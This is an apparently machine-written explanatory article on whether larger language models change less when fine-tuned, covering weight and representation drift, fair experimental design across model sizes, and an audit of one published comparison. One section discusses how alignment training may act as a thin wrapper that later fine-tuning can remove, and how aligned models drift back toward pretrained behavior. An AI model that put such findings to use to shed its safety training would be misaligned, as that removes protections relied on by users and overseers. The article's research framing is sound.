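# Do larger language models change less when fine-tuned? Testing the claim and what it means for alignment training

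## The claim that larger models change less when fine-tuned

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers fine-tune nearly every model in public use, for example to follow instructions, write code or refuse dangerous requests. Researchers commonly believe that fine-tuning causes less internal change in larger models, because a large model already contains most of what a new task requires. This is plausible and some evidence supports it, but the belief combines three separate claims, and "larger" has at least four meanings, so two papers that seem to confirm it may have measured different things.

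### From base model to fine-tuned model

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a current model has billions of them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well in a huge text collection. The result is a base model, which continues text even when a user might want an answer. Given the question "What is the capital of Italy?", it may produce another quiz question because, as the training guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains, quiz questions in its training text usually come in batches.

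The later stages turn this predictor into an assistant. Usually the developer first trains the model to imitate good answers, then trains it on preferences between answers, and finally applies reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. All of these stages are fine-tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. According to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, leading models have more than a trillion parameters and learn from tens of trillions of tokens in pretraining, while the datasets for later training may hold only megabits or gigabits of information.

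Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. If Φ₀ stands for the base model's weights, training ends at Φ₀ + ΔΦ, and the update ΔΦ has as many entries as Φ₀. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. It freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns, where r, the rank, is small. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, a matrix with 12,288 rows and columns holds about 151 million numbers, and a rank-4 update trains only 98,304. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. The product BA can still change every entry of W₀ by a large amount, so the small number of trained values doesn't indicate how far the matrix ends up from where it began.

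To see what the weights do, one has to look at the layout of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream, which holds one vector for each position in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, layer ℓ computes

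h′ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁), then hₗ = h′ + MLP(h′)

where hₗ is the residual stream after layer ℓ. The attention part consists of several attention heads. Each head gives the earlier positions shares that add up to one and copies a weighted mix of their information forward. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The values that all these parts produce on a given input are the model's activations. Weights stay the same from one input to the next once training has ended; activations differ with every input.

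A mechanism is the internal computation that produces a behavior, whether or not anyone has located it. A circuit is the set of components and connections that researchers have found to carry a particular behavior. The best-known example involves induction heads. When a text contains A B C and later A B, two attention heads in different layers work together to find the earlier A B and raise the probability of C. Barez and colleagues point out that a base model and its fine-tuned version can differ in two ways. A circuit can exist in only one of the models, or it can exist in both but be used differently. Mechanism reuse means that fine-tuning produces a new behavior mostly from mechanisms the base model already had.

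### Three claims in one sentence

"Larger models change less" can mean any of the following:

- **The weights move less.** The distance between the weights before and after fine-tuning, or weight drift, shrinks as models grow.
- **The representations move less.** Given the same inputs, the base model and the fine-tuned model produce more similar activations. The gap between them is representation drift.
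- **The same mechanisms still carry the behavior.** Larger models get more of the new behavior through mechanism reuse.

A toy model with a single attention head shows how these can differ. It labels product reviews as good or bad from two clues, a star rating and a closing word, each of which counts as +1 or −1. Weights *a* and *b* control how much the head attends to each clue. The head computes the scores 200*a* for the rating and 200*b* for the closing word, and the softmax function turns them into shares of attention. A third weight, *u*, multiplies whatever the head copies, and the sign of the result is the label. In the base model, *a* = 1.00, *b* = 0.98 and *u* = 1. The rating therefore leads by four points, which gives it 98% of the attention, so it decides the label. The table shows three ways fine-tuning might change the model. Relative weight change is the size of the update divided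 by the size of the original weights, where size is the square root of the sum of squares.

| Change | Relative weight change | Effect on the head's output | Deciding clue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* falls from 1.00 to 0.96 | 2% | Reverses sign on reviews whose clues disagree | Closing word |
| *b* rises from 0.98 to 3.00 | 117% | None on reviews whose clues agree | Closing word |
| *u* rises from 1 to 3 | 116% | Triples on every review | Star rating, as before |

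Lowering *a* barely changes the weights, but it changes how the model computes its answer and reverses the output on mixed reviews. Raising *b* changes the weights a lot and changes which clue decides the output. This reverses the output on mixed reviews, but someone who tests only on reviews with matching clues will see no change. Tripling *u* greatly changes both the weights and the activations, but the model still computes its answer the same way. So each of the three claims can hold while the other two fail, and whether the claim about representations holds also depends on which inputs the tester picks.

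Real models have thousands of heads and no such simple switches, but the same gaps appear in them. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small to medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets. But Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the weight matrices the two methods produce have very different structures. Two methods can therefore perform equally well while updating the weights in quite different ways.

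Fine-tuning can also leave clear traces in a model's activations while barely changing its weights. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier research that found fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to their pretrained versions in weight space. The researchers subtracted the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's on the first five tokens of unrelated web text. From these differences, they could identify the subject of the training, such as cake baking or risky investments, in models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Closeness in weights is therefore not proof that little changed, though these models were trained on unusually uniform data, and mixing in ordinary text removed most of the trace.

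A model's behavior can change even when its internal representations don't. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis in which the model's internal features are fixed and only the final matrix that turns them into token scores is trained. The scores start to change immediately, in proportion to the difference between the old and new target probabilities. Behavior can also change without any change to the weights. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), fixing the first two tokens of a base model's response brought its reasoning close to that of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Seeing a behavior after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the model lacked the ability before.

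### What "larger" can mean

A larger model usually means one with more parameters, and "scale" here means parameter count unless stated otherwise. But larger models have usually also been pretrained on more tokens and with more compute, which grows with both parameters and tokens, and they may have learned from better data. Any of these factors could make a model change less when fine-tuned, and comparing two off-the-shelf models doesn't separate their effects.

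Data quality is the easiest of the four to overlook, and it can matter a great deal at a fixed size. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, through roughly 4 trillion tokens of pretraining. For the last 51 billion or so tokens, little more than 1% of the total, its developers used curated text and lowered the learning rate. Accuracy rose from 38% to 98% on a task of copying a color from the prompt, and from 2% to 37% on addition. The study also measured how necessary a circuit was by removing it. For a task of working out who receives something in a sentence, that measure fell from 50–70% before the curated stage to 9–13% after it. Fine-tuning the model for addition would therefore start from a very different place before and after that stage, even though the parameter count was the same.

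Researchers sometimes pick their models with this in mind. For its first reinforcement learning experiments, on two standard sets of mathematics problems, Thinking Machines used Llama-3.1-8B, a base model from Meta, because the pretraining data of the rival Qwen models was known to improve their mathematics, which would have blurred what reinforcement learning itself taught. (A larger follow-up on harder problems did use a Qwen base model.)

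### Where the belief comes from

The argument for this claim is that a larger model has the capacity to learn more features, which are internal patterns that stand for concepts. A new task is then more likely to need a combination of features the model already has. Fine-tuning only has to turn some of them up and others down, so the model changes less.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same claim in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, and credit larger models with "richer reusable features". They fully fine-tuned four models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, then measured how far the attention patterns moved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. The average was about 7 to 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and about 0 to 1 in Llama-2-7B.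 The gap is large, but the two models belong to different generations of Meta's Llama series, and on translation the smaller one made three passes over the data while the larger made one. In the same experiments, the layers whose attention changed most were often not the layers the task depended on, so attention change is not a reliable sign of which layers matter.

Li and colleagues support the general principle by citing a 2021 paper on representational collapse during fine-tuning. The better-known measurement involving model size comes from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020). It found that larger models tend to have a lower intrinsic dimension, which is the minimum number of adjustable values needed to reach 90% of full fine-tuning performance. This measures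 how small an adjustment can be, but ordinary fine-tuning can make a much larger one.

The step from "turn features up" to "change less" is the weakest in the argument, and the original LoRA paper shows why. Hu and colleagues examined one attention matrix in the 48th layer of GPT-3 after a rank-4 update. In the directions that the update used, the pretrained matrix had a norm of only 0.32, against 0.02 for random directions and 21.67 for its own strongest four. So the update worked along directions that pretraining had learned but left faint. It then amplified them roughly 21-fold, and came to about 11% of the norm of the whole matrix. This looks like mechanism reuse, at least in the weights, and it took a substantial change to bring about. (The experiment covered one very large model, so it cannot say whether small models behave differently.)

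Reuse also requires that the model learned something reusable in pretraining, which parameter count alone does not guarantee. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model pretrained only on error-free mathematical solutions had not learned to correct errors. Fine-tuning could not add the skill unless it ran for about as long as pretraining.

The type of fine-tuning also affects how much a model reuses what its base model could already do, so two models of the same size can differ. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) steered base models at selected tokens to see how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could recover without retraining. They recovered more of it in larger models, which fits the claim. But when the reasoning model had been trained with reinforcement learning, steering 5 to 12% of the tokens recovered most of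 the gap, whereas models trained to imitate a stronger teacher seemed to have learned new mechanisms.

### Why it matters for alignment training

Alignment training, which aims to make a model honest, helpful and unwilling to do harm, is a form of fine-tuning, so general findings about fine-tuning bear on how deep a model's safety goes. Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. The model typically learned a thin "wrapper" on top of them. When the wrapper hid a capability, further training on a task where that capability was useful restored it within a few gradient steps. A developer who adapts a safe model for a harmless-looking purpose could accidentally remove its safety wrapper.

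If larger models do change less, safety training might be a thinner wrapper in them and so easier to undo. That would fit the finding of elasticity, the tendency of aligned models to slide back towards their pretrained behavior. Alternatively, a larger base model might already have good concepts of harm and honesty, which alignment training connects to behavior so firmly that the training is hard to undo. The two-token experiments provide a hint of such concepts, since a suitable opening made a base model refuse harmful requests more selectively, closer to the way its aligned versions do. We can't tell which explanation is right just from knowing that the weights moved little.

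A test of the claim should start with models that differ in size and as little else as possible, each given equal fine-tuning, because a mistake here spoils every later measurement. The next step is to measure how far the weights moved, and how far the activations and outputs moved on a fixed set of inputs. These measurements do not show whether the fine-tuned model still relies on its old mechanisms, so the tester should then intervene on those mechanisms directly. Later tests can examine how small an adjustment would have been enough, and vary pretraining tokens and parameter count separately.

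We can only then answer the safety questions of whether narrow bad training spreads further in larger models and whether alignment training gets harder or easier to remove. Nearly all of this work needs access to the weights, so its results come mainly from open models far smaller than the leading commercial systems. Whether those results also hold for closed systems is a separate question.

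## Setting up a fair comparison between model sizes

It is hard to compare fairly how much a small model and a large one change when fine-tuned, because the two can't get the same training in every respect. If both see the same data the same number of times, they will probably end at different losses. If they end at the same loss, one of them has usually trained for less time. The tester has to decide what to hold equal, and that decision alone can create a size effect or hide one.

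### Choosing the models

The safest starting point is one model family, meaning models of several sizes that one developer built to the same design and trained on similar data. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3 models at six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They passed over newer Qwen releases because those did not offer the same range of sizes, and a wide range matters more here than having the latest model.

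Mixing model families makes the result hard to interpret. *CapTrack* (2026) pooled models from different families into small, medium and large groups and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities after further training. Size may not matter, or differences between families may have hidden its effect. Aghajanyan and colleagues faced the same problem in their work on intrinsic dimension. They wrote that the best experiment would fix the pretraining method and vary only the size, but they lacked the resources to train that many models. They instead used existing models from eight families and argued that the trend was strong enough to be visible despite the differences between them.

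One model family isn't quite enough either, because the trend with size can reverse between families. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured how steeply representation drift rises from early to late layers when every layer gets updates of the same relative size. In Meta's OPT family, the slope fell from 0.296 at 125 million parameters to 0.099 at 1.3 billion. In the Pythia family, it rose from zero at 160 million to 0.265 at 1.4 billion. Two families with at least three sizes each is a sensible minimum.

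### Fixing the data and the method

Every model should train on the same examples, with the same prompt format, length limit and rule about which tokens count towards the loss. O'Neill and colleagues gave each model 5,000 examples and kept a run only if it beat its own base model on held-out data. This filter is worth copying, because the drift in a run that learned nothing is weak evidence of how much a model must change to learn.

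The fine-tuning method tends to change with model size because larger models need more memory. Billa's graphics card had 24 gigabytes, so the models of 2.7 billion parameters and above were trained with LoRA and the smaller ones in full. Any trend across that boundary mixes the effect of size with the effect of method. At 1.3 billion parameters, the card could fit only 8 examples at a time, against 32 for the small models. Billa solved this with gradient accumulation, which adds up the results from four groups of 8 before updating the weights, so each update still used 32 examples. Billa also kept the number of updates the same, at 15,625.

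### Deciding what to equalize

An optimizer step is one update of the weights, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. They are linked by

steps = examples × epochs ÷ batch size

where batch size is the number of examples behind each update.

Researchers usually train each model for the same number of epochs, but this gives the same number of steps only if the batch sizes match. If the larger model gets a smaller batch to save memory, it receives more updates. O'Neill and colleagues found that smaller batches led to lower loss over one epoch because of the additional updates. These updates can also make the larger model change more, which can hide a real effect of size.

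Even with equal batches, models of different sizes can be at different stages of learning after the same number of epochs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports pretraining five models, from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, on the same billion tokens. From smallest to largest, they reached their lowest loss after 15.3, 7.9, 5.8, 4.1 and 3.6 epochs. The larger models' loss also rose faster afterward. If fine-tuning behaves similarly, three epochs could leave a small model still learning the task and a large one memorizing examples.

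Comparing models at **equal steps** measures how far the same number of updates moves each one. The result depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate for LoRA stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For full fine-tuning it was about 0.00003, with a slight downward drift in Qwen that they could not distinguish from zero. A shared rate is therefore defensible over that range, but it has to be a good one, because at three times the best LoRA rate the larger models became unstable first.

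Developers often lower the learning rate as models get wider. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), for example, lowered it in inverse proportion to width. This is a reasonable way to train, but it gives wider models smaller updates from the start. If a paper using this recipe reports that larger models drift less, the lower learning rate may explain part of the difference.

Work on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, shows how much the learning rate matters. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), one fully fine-tuned model kept 55.0% of its earlier accuracy at the lowest learning rate and 3.7% at the highest. Its attention became broader at the lowest rate and more concentrated at the highest, so even the direction of the change depended on the rate. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned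 CLIP* (2026) found that comparisons between full fine-tuning and LoRA changed materially once both used the same rates.

Models can be compared at **equal final loss**, so that each has learned the task equally well. But larger base models usually start at a lower loss, so they need less training to reach any given level and will tend to drift less. That smaller drift is the effect itself if the claim is that larger models need less change to reach a given standard. But if the claim is that the same training changes a larger model less, the larger model may have drifted less only because its training stopped sooner.

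Two models can also reach the same loss after very different amounts of change. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models at several learning rates and compared them at the same training loss. Higher rates rotated the models' representations further from the base model's and damaged their general abilities more. This happens because, within one step, the rotation grows in proportion to the learning rate, but the drop in loss grows more slowly. Suppose a small step rotates the representations by 1 unit and lowers the loss by 1 unit, while a step twice as large rotates them by 2 units and lowers the loss by only 1.6. Lowering the loss by 8 units then takes either eight small steps, with 8 units of rotation, or five large steps, with 10.

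**Equal final score** has the same weakness. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools with two different settings. The two models' scores on the new task differed by only 1.03 percentage points, but one model kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. They saw the same pattern at 14 billion parameters. Neither the distance the weights moved nor the training loss distinguished the runs that forgot badly from those that didn't. Matching on drift is not enough either. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization* (2026), updates with nearly identical drift produced quite different accuracy depending on which layers they changed.

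No single way of matching the models is right, so the best design doesn't rely on one. For each size, the tester trains at several learning rates, saves copies of the model along the way, and plots drift against improvement over the base model. If the larger model's points are below the smaller model's throughout, the larger model changed less for the same gain at every stopping point. If the points cross or overlap, the size effect depends on the stopping point. Plotting drift against the final score as well helps, because a model that starts near the maximum score has little left to gain. With four sizes, five learning rates and three random seeds, this takes 60 runs per dataset, which is a lot, though O'Neill and colleagues planned 1,008.

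### Auditing a published comparison

The attention comparison by Li and colleagues shows how these choices play out. Their four models were GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters), Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B, and they used six datasets, two each for sentiment, question answering and English–French translation. For head *h* in layer *ℓ*, they measured the change in attention as

ΔA(ℓ, h) = (1/n) Σₖ (1/dₖ) Σᵢ KL(Pₖᵢ ‖ Qₖᵢ)

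Here *n* is the number of test texts and *dₖ* is the length of text *k* in tokens. Pₖᵢ lists the shares of attention that the head gives to earlier tokens when it processes token *i* in the base model, and Qₖᵢ lists the same shares after fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q), is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over those tokens. Averaging the result over the heads in each layer gives the measure that was about 7 to 10 for the 1B Llama and 0 to 1 for the 7B one.

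The first of these figures, an average divergence of 7 to 10, is surprisingly large. If fine-tuning had destroyed a head's pattern completely, leaving its attention spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, the divergence could be at most log(1,000), or about 6.9 using natural logarithms. For a 30-token sentence it could be at most 3.4. The high average therefore means that either the fine-tuned heads put almost no attention where the base model's heads had put most of theirs, or a few extreme heads dominate the average. The paper's separate check of activations suggests a milder change, with a similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 in the later layers, which changed most, on a scale where 1 means unchanged. Anyone who wants to build on the result should first look at some raw attention patterns.

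The design also doesn't include two sizes of model from the same family. The two Llamas are from different generations and have different tokenizers, and the newer one had much more pretraining text per parameter. Their training differed too. This table shows the number of steps, calculated from the published settings.

| Dataset | Examples | 1B: epochs, batch size | 1B: steps | 7B: epochs, batch size | 7B: steps |
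|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment) | 9,900 | 3, 32 | 928 | 2, 8 | 2,475 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 15,000 | 3, 32 | 1,406 | 2, 16 | 1,875 |
| SQuAD (questions) | 9,900 | 2, 32 | 619 | 2, 8 | 2,475 |
| CoQA (questions) | 36,000 | 2, 32 | 2,250 | 1, 8 | 4,500 |
| KDE4 (translation) | 27,000 | 3, 32 | 2,531 | 1, 8 | 3,375 |
| Tatoeba (translation) | 36,000 | 3, 32 | 3,375 | 1, 8 | 4,500 |

The 7B model made fewer passes over the data on five of the six datasets, which might have limited its change and widened the reported gap. But it received more updates on all six, up to four times as many, at the same learning rate of 0.00002, which should have narrowed the gap. Its smaller batches could have widened or narrowed it, because they make each update noisier, but noisy updates partly cancel out.

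Other differences probably widened the gap. On the sentiment tasks, texts were cut off at 256 tokens for the 7B model and 512 for the 1B model, so the larger model may have trained on less of the longer Yelp reviews. Rofin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which longer pretraining made models forget more after fine-tuning, so the newer 1B model might change more because of its pretraining rather than its size.

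The two models also had different amounts to learn. On KDE4, fine-tuning raised the 1B model's score by 188% and the 7B model's by only 10%. On Yelp, it raised the 1B model's score by 34% and the 7B model's by 91%. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the 7B model must have started at 52% or lower on Yelp, about what guessing would achieve on a two-way choice. Fine-tuning may mostly have taught it the answer format.

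Only a rerun could show how these effects add up. The step counts do not explain the gap and, if anything, make it more surprising. The difference in model generations and the measurement itself are more likely explanations. A rerun would take little compute, since Li and colleagues used about 14 GPU hours in total. The Qwen3 models would be a good choice, with gradient accumulation keeping the batch size at 32.

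There is some evidence for and against the claim. In its favor, Li and colleagues trained each model on one task and then tested it on tasks of a different kind, and the 7B model lost less performance than the 1B model in 18 of 24 pairings. Against it, *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared attention before and after instruction tuning in 7B and 13B Llama models, and only one tuned model, the 13B Vicuna, changed by more than the reference level. The result from Li and colleagues has the same limits as this attention result, because both of their models lost performance for reasons that may have nothing to do with size.

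### What the citation supports

Li and colleagues call their result broadly consistent with "Aghajanyan et al., 2021", which they list as *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020). Billa uses the same label for the paper on intrinsic dimension.

That paper defines representational collapse as the loss of generally useful representations during fine-tuning. Its proposed remedy adds random noise to the model's input representations and penalizes large changes in its output. The experiments compare training methods, mostly on one size of model at a time, and do not test whether larger models have richer features or need smaller changes. The paper also warns that the distance between old and new representations is not a sufficient measure of damage, since adding a constant to every representation changes the distance but loses no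 information.

The intrinsic-dimension paper would have been a better citation because it reports a trend with model size, though not in how much ordinary fine-tuning changes a model. Neither paper supports the claim about attention.

### Where change happens and where it matters

The paper's finding about layers is more useful than its finding about model size. Li and colleagues used edge attribution patching, which estimates how much each connection inside a model contributes to its answers, to pick the 400 most important connections for each task. Disrupting those connections cut performance by 79 to 86%, while disrupting 400 random ones cut it by 44 to 67%. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers that had changed most.

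Billa's results suggest that a layer can change a lot partly because it is close to the output, where training pushes hardest, rather than because the task depends on it. In ordinary fine-tuning, layers closer to the output changed more in 189 of 190 runs. When Billa forced every layer to take updates of the same relative size, this pattern remained in some models and disappeared in others.

So drift is a poor sign of mechanism reuse. A layer that changes a lot may have little to do with the task, and a layer that barely changes may already have been crucial or may have changed in a small way that matters. Li and colleagues looked for the important components in the fine-tuned models, so their study alone can't settle whether fine-tuning reuses mechanisms. Showing reuse would also require finding those components in the base model and checking that they do the same work there.

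Some of their other results do show that components can serve several tasks. When two tasks shared more of their important connections, training on one tended to hurt the other more. Freezing the shared components during training improved performance on the second task by 2 to 84% compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers ran this test only on the 0.5B and 1B models, so it doesn't show whether such interference is weaker in larger models.

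The overlap between the important attention heads and the pattern-copying induction heads reached 16.66% in GPT-2 Small but at most 4.34% in Llama-2-7B. This may not mean that larger models reuse general mechanisms less, because the cutoff was 400 connections for every model. GPT-2 Small has only 144 attention heads and Llama-2-7B has 1,024, so the same cutoff includes a much larger share of the small model.

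### A checklist for comparing sizes

1. State which of the three claims is under test: smaller weight drift, smaller representation drift or more mechanism reuse.
2. Use at least three sizes from one family and repeat the test in a second family. Report each family separately.
3. Check that the models in a family really share a generation, a tokenizer and similar pretraining data.
4. Give every model the same examples, prompt format, length limit and fine-tuning method. If memory forces a smaller batch, use gradient accumulation.
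5. Publish the steps, epochs, batch size and learning rate for every run, so that readers can work out what differed.
6. Try several learning rates at every size. Do not lower the rate for larger models without also showing results at a shared rate.
7. Exclude runs that did not beat their own base model, and say how many there were.
8. Report the starting score, the final score and performance on unrelated tasks. Plot drift against improvement, and do not rely on a single stopping point.
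9. Repeat each run with at least three random seeds.
10. Check whether any fixed cutoff, such as a set number of connections, covers a different share of a small model than of a large one.
11. Compare surprisingly large values with a simple ceiling or a random baseline, and look at the raw data behind them.
12. Read the papers cited in support of a size trend, and check that they varied size.

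## Measuring how far the weights move

The simplest way to compare how much two models changed after comparable training is to subtract each model's old weights from its new ones. This needs no test inputs and little compute. But the result depends on the norm, the model's width and the learning rate, which can make the measured change rise or fall with model size. Among released models, the larger members of a family have usually moved less relative to their starting weights. Their training recipes differ in ways outsiders can't fully see, though, and even a well-controlled result would not show that larger models reuse more of what they know.

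### Five measures of one update

Let W be a weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and let ΔW be the change that fine-tuning makes to it. A matrix stretches inputs along a set of perpendicular directions, and the stretching factors are its singular values.

- **Absolute Frobenius distance**, ‖ΔW‖, is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes.
- **Relative weight change** is ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖, the same distance as a share of the original matrix's norm.
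- **Root-mean-square change per parameter** is ‖ΔW‖ / √(mn), the typical movement of a single weight.
- **Spectral norm**, σ₁(ΔW), is the largest singular value, or the most that the update can stretch any input. Dividing it by σ₁(W) gives the relative spectral change.
- **Stable rank** is ‖ΔW‖² / σ₁(ΔW)². It is 1 when the whole update lies along one direction and grows as more directions share its strength.

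All five describe weights, and weights can differ a lot between models that behave identically. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, randomly reordered the hidden units in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which doesn't change the MLP's output. The cosine similarity between the MLP's weights and those of the instruct version, which Alibaba tuned to follow instructions, fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

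Weight distance is therefore meaningful only between a model and its true parent, which is not always the obvious one. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found that the fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B model had a cosine similarity of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base. A checkpoint on a side branch had a similarity of 0.995 and was evidently the real parent. The difference between the fine-tuned model and the main release still had a stable rank typical of a normal update, so a tester should check the cosine similarity first.

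### The same training at two widths

In a hypothetical example, two square matrices are 1,024 and 4,096 wide. Their entries are random with a standard deviation of 1/√n, where n is the width, which is about 0.031 for the smaller matrix and 0.016 for the larger. Fine-tuning then moves every entry in both matrices up or down by 0.001.

The original matrices have Frobenius norms of √n, which is 32 at the smaller width and 64 at the larger. The updates have norms of 0.001 × n, or 1.024 and 4.096, so the relative changes are 3.2% and 6.4%. The update's spectral norm also depends on the pattern of signs. If the signs line up so that the update has rank one, its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm. If the signs are random, its spectral norm is about 2 × 0.001 × √n. The original random matrices have a spectral norm of about 2 at either width.

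| Measure | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square change per parameter | 0.001 | 0.001 | None |
| Absolute Frobenius distance | 1.02 | 4.10 | 4 times |
| Relative weight change | 3.2% | 6.4% | 2 times |
| Relative spectral change, aligned signs | 0.51 | 2.05 | 4 times |
| Relative spectral change, random signs | 3.2% | 6.4% | 2 times |
| Stable rank, aligned signs | 1 | 1 | None |
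| Stable rank, random signs | 256 | 1,024 | 4 times |

The wider model changed by the same amount, twice as much or four times as much, depending on the measure. The increase is largest for an input that lies along the update's one direction, because thousands of tiny changes add up. At width 4,096, the update stretches that input twice as strongly as the original matrix stretches any input.

Real updates fall between these two extremes. Altaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples. In the query matrices, which help decide where attention goes, the update had a stable rank of about 29 out of a possible 896, while a random matrix would have about 226. The update's strongest direction was therefore almost three times as strong as that of a random update with the same Frobenius norm.

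Measures that only count directions miss this structure. By one such count, updates across the whole model used 97% of the available directions, compared with 99.6% for random noise, which makes fine-tuning look almost structureless. The stable rank of the same updates was 4.5 times lower than that of noise.

Pretrained matrices aren't random either. The original query matrices had a stable rank of about 52, so their largest singular value was about twice that of a random matrix with the same norm. This would roughly halve the relative spectral changes in the table. The assumption that entries shrink as 1/√n is a more serious simplification. If trained weights had the same typical size at both widths, the relative weight change would also be the same at both. A tester should therefore report the typical size of the original weights along with the change.

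### The learning rate sets much of the distance

The example assumed that every weight moves by the same amount at either width. This is roughly what happens under Adam, the optimizer that most developers use for fine-tuning. At each step it changes a weight by

−η × m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares and ε is a tiny constant. If the gradient is 0.1 at every step, then m and √v are both 0.1, so the weight moves by η. If the gradient is 0.0001 at every step, the weight still moves by about η. The size of the gradient cancels out, and with it most of the influence of the model's size. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, put the typical step near η and the largest possible step at about 10η under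 the usual settings.

The total distance then depends on the number of steps and how consistently they point in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.00002, a weight moves by 0.001 after 50 steps in one direction, or typically after about 2,500 steps in random directions. Altaf's instruction run started near that rate, lowered it over 1,840 steps, and moved the weights by a root-mean-square 0.00055, compared with about 0.00053 for steps in random directions.

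Several of Altaf's other runs on the same model suggest that this distance reflects the amount of training more than what the model learned:

- Training on Python code for 680 steps gave a total Frobenius distance of 6.3, and 1,820 steps gave 10.1. The instruction run, at 1,840 steps, gave 10.4.
- Training on Wikipedia articles gave 12.1. Training on the same articles with the words scrambled, which leaves little to learn, gave 12.3.
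- Training on human-style preferences between answers gave 1.37. So did a control run that swapped the better and worse answers in a random half of the pairs. The first model learned to prefer the better answer 65% of the time on new pairs, and the control stayed at chance.

The rule is only approximate. With the same learning rate and number of steps, SmolLM2-360M moved 14.9 on the instruction data, further than the larger Qwen2.5-0.5B. The rule still implies that comparisons at unequal steps are not very informative, so the equal-step control matters for every kind of drift.

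The best-known scheme for lowering the learning rate in wider models is maximal update parametrization, which sets initial weights and learning rates so that each layer's activations change by a similar amount at any width. For the large hidden matrices under Adam, it divides the learning rate by the width. In the example, the wider model's entries would then move by 0.00025 instead of 0.001, and an aligned update would produce a relative spectral change of 0.51 at both widths. But the relative weight change falls to 1.6% in the wider model, half that of the narrower one. Someone who measured only relative weight change would conclude that the larger model changed less, even though the rule was designed to make the two change equally.

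### Wide networks can learn with tiny changes

There is also a theoretical reason to expect small drift in large models, regardless of what they already know. Suppose an output needs to rise by 1, and moving any single weight by a small amount moves the output by 0.01 times that amount. With a million such weights, each has to move by only 0.0001, and the update has a norm of 0.1. With 100 million weights, each moves by 0.000001 and the norm is 0.01. Real networks are less simple, but in very wide ones the change needed can become negligible compared with the weights.

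When the weights θ barely move from their starting values θ₀, the output is nearly a linear function of them:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Researchers call this the kernel or "lazy" regime. The kernel is the dot product of the gradients for two inputs, and it determines how much training on one input changes the answer to the other. In this regime the kernel stays fixed throughout training. The original theory, from 2018, applies to infinitely wide networks that start from random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so it has no useful mechanisms to reuse, and it can still fit new data with almost no relative change. Small drift in a large language model might therefore come from mechanism reuse or simply from width. (Maximal update parametrization aims to keep wide networks out of this regime, so that they continue to learn new features.)

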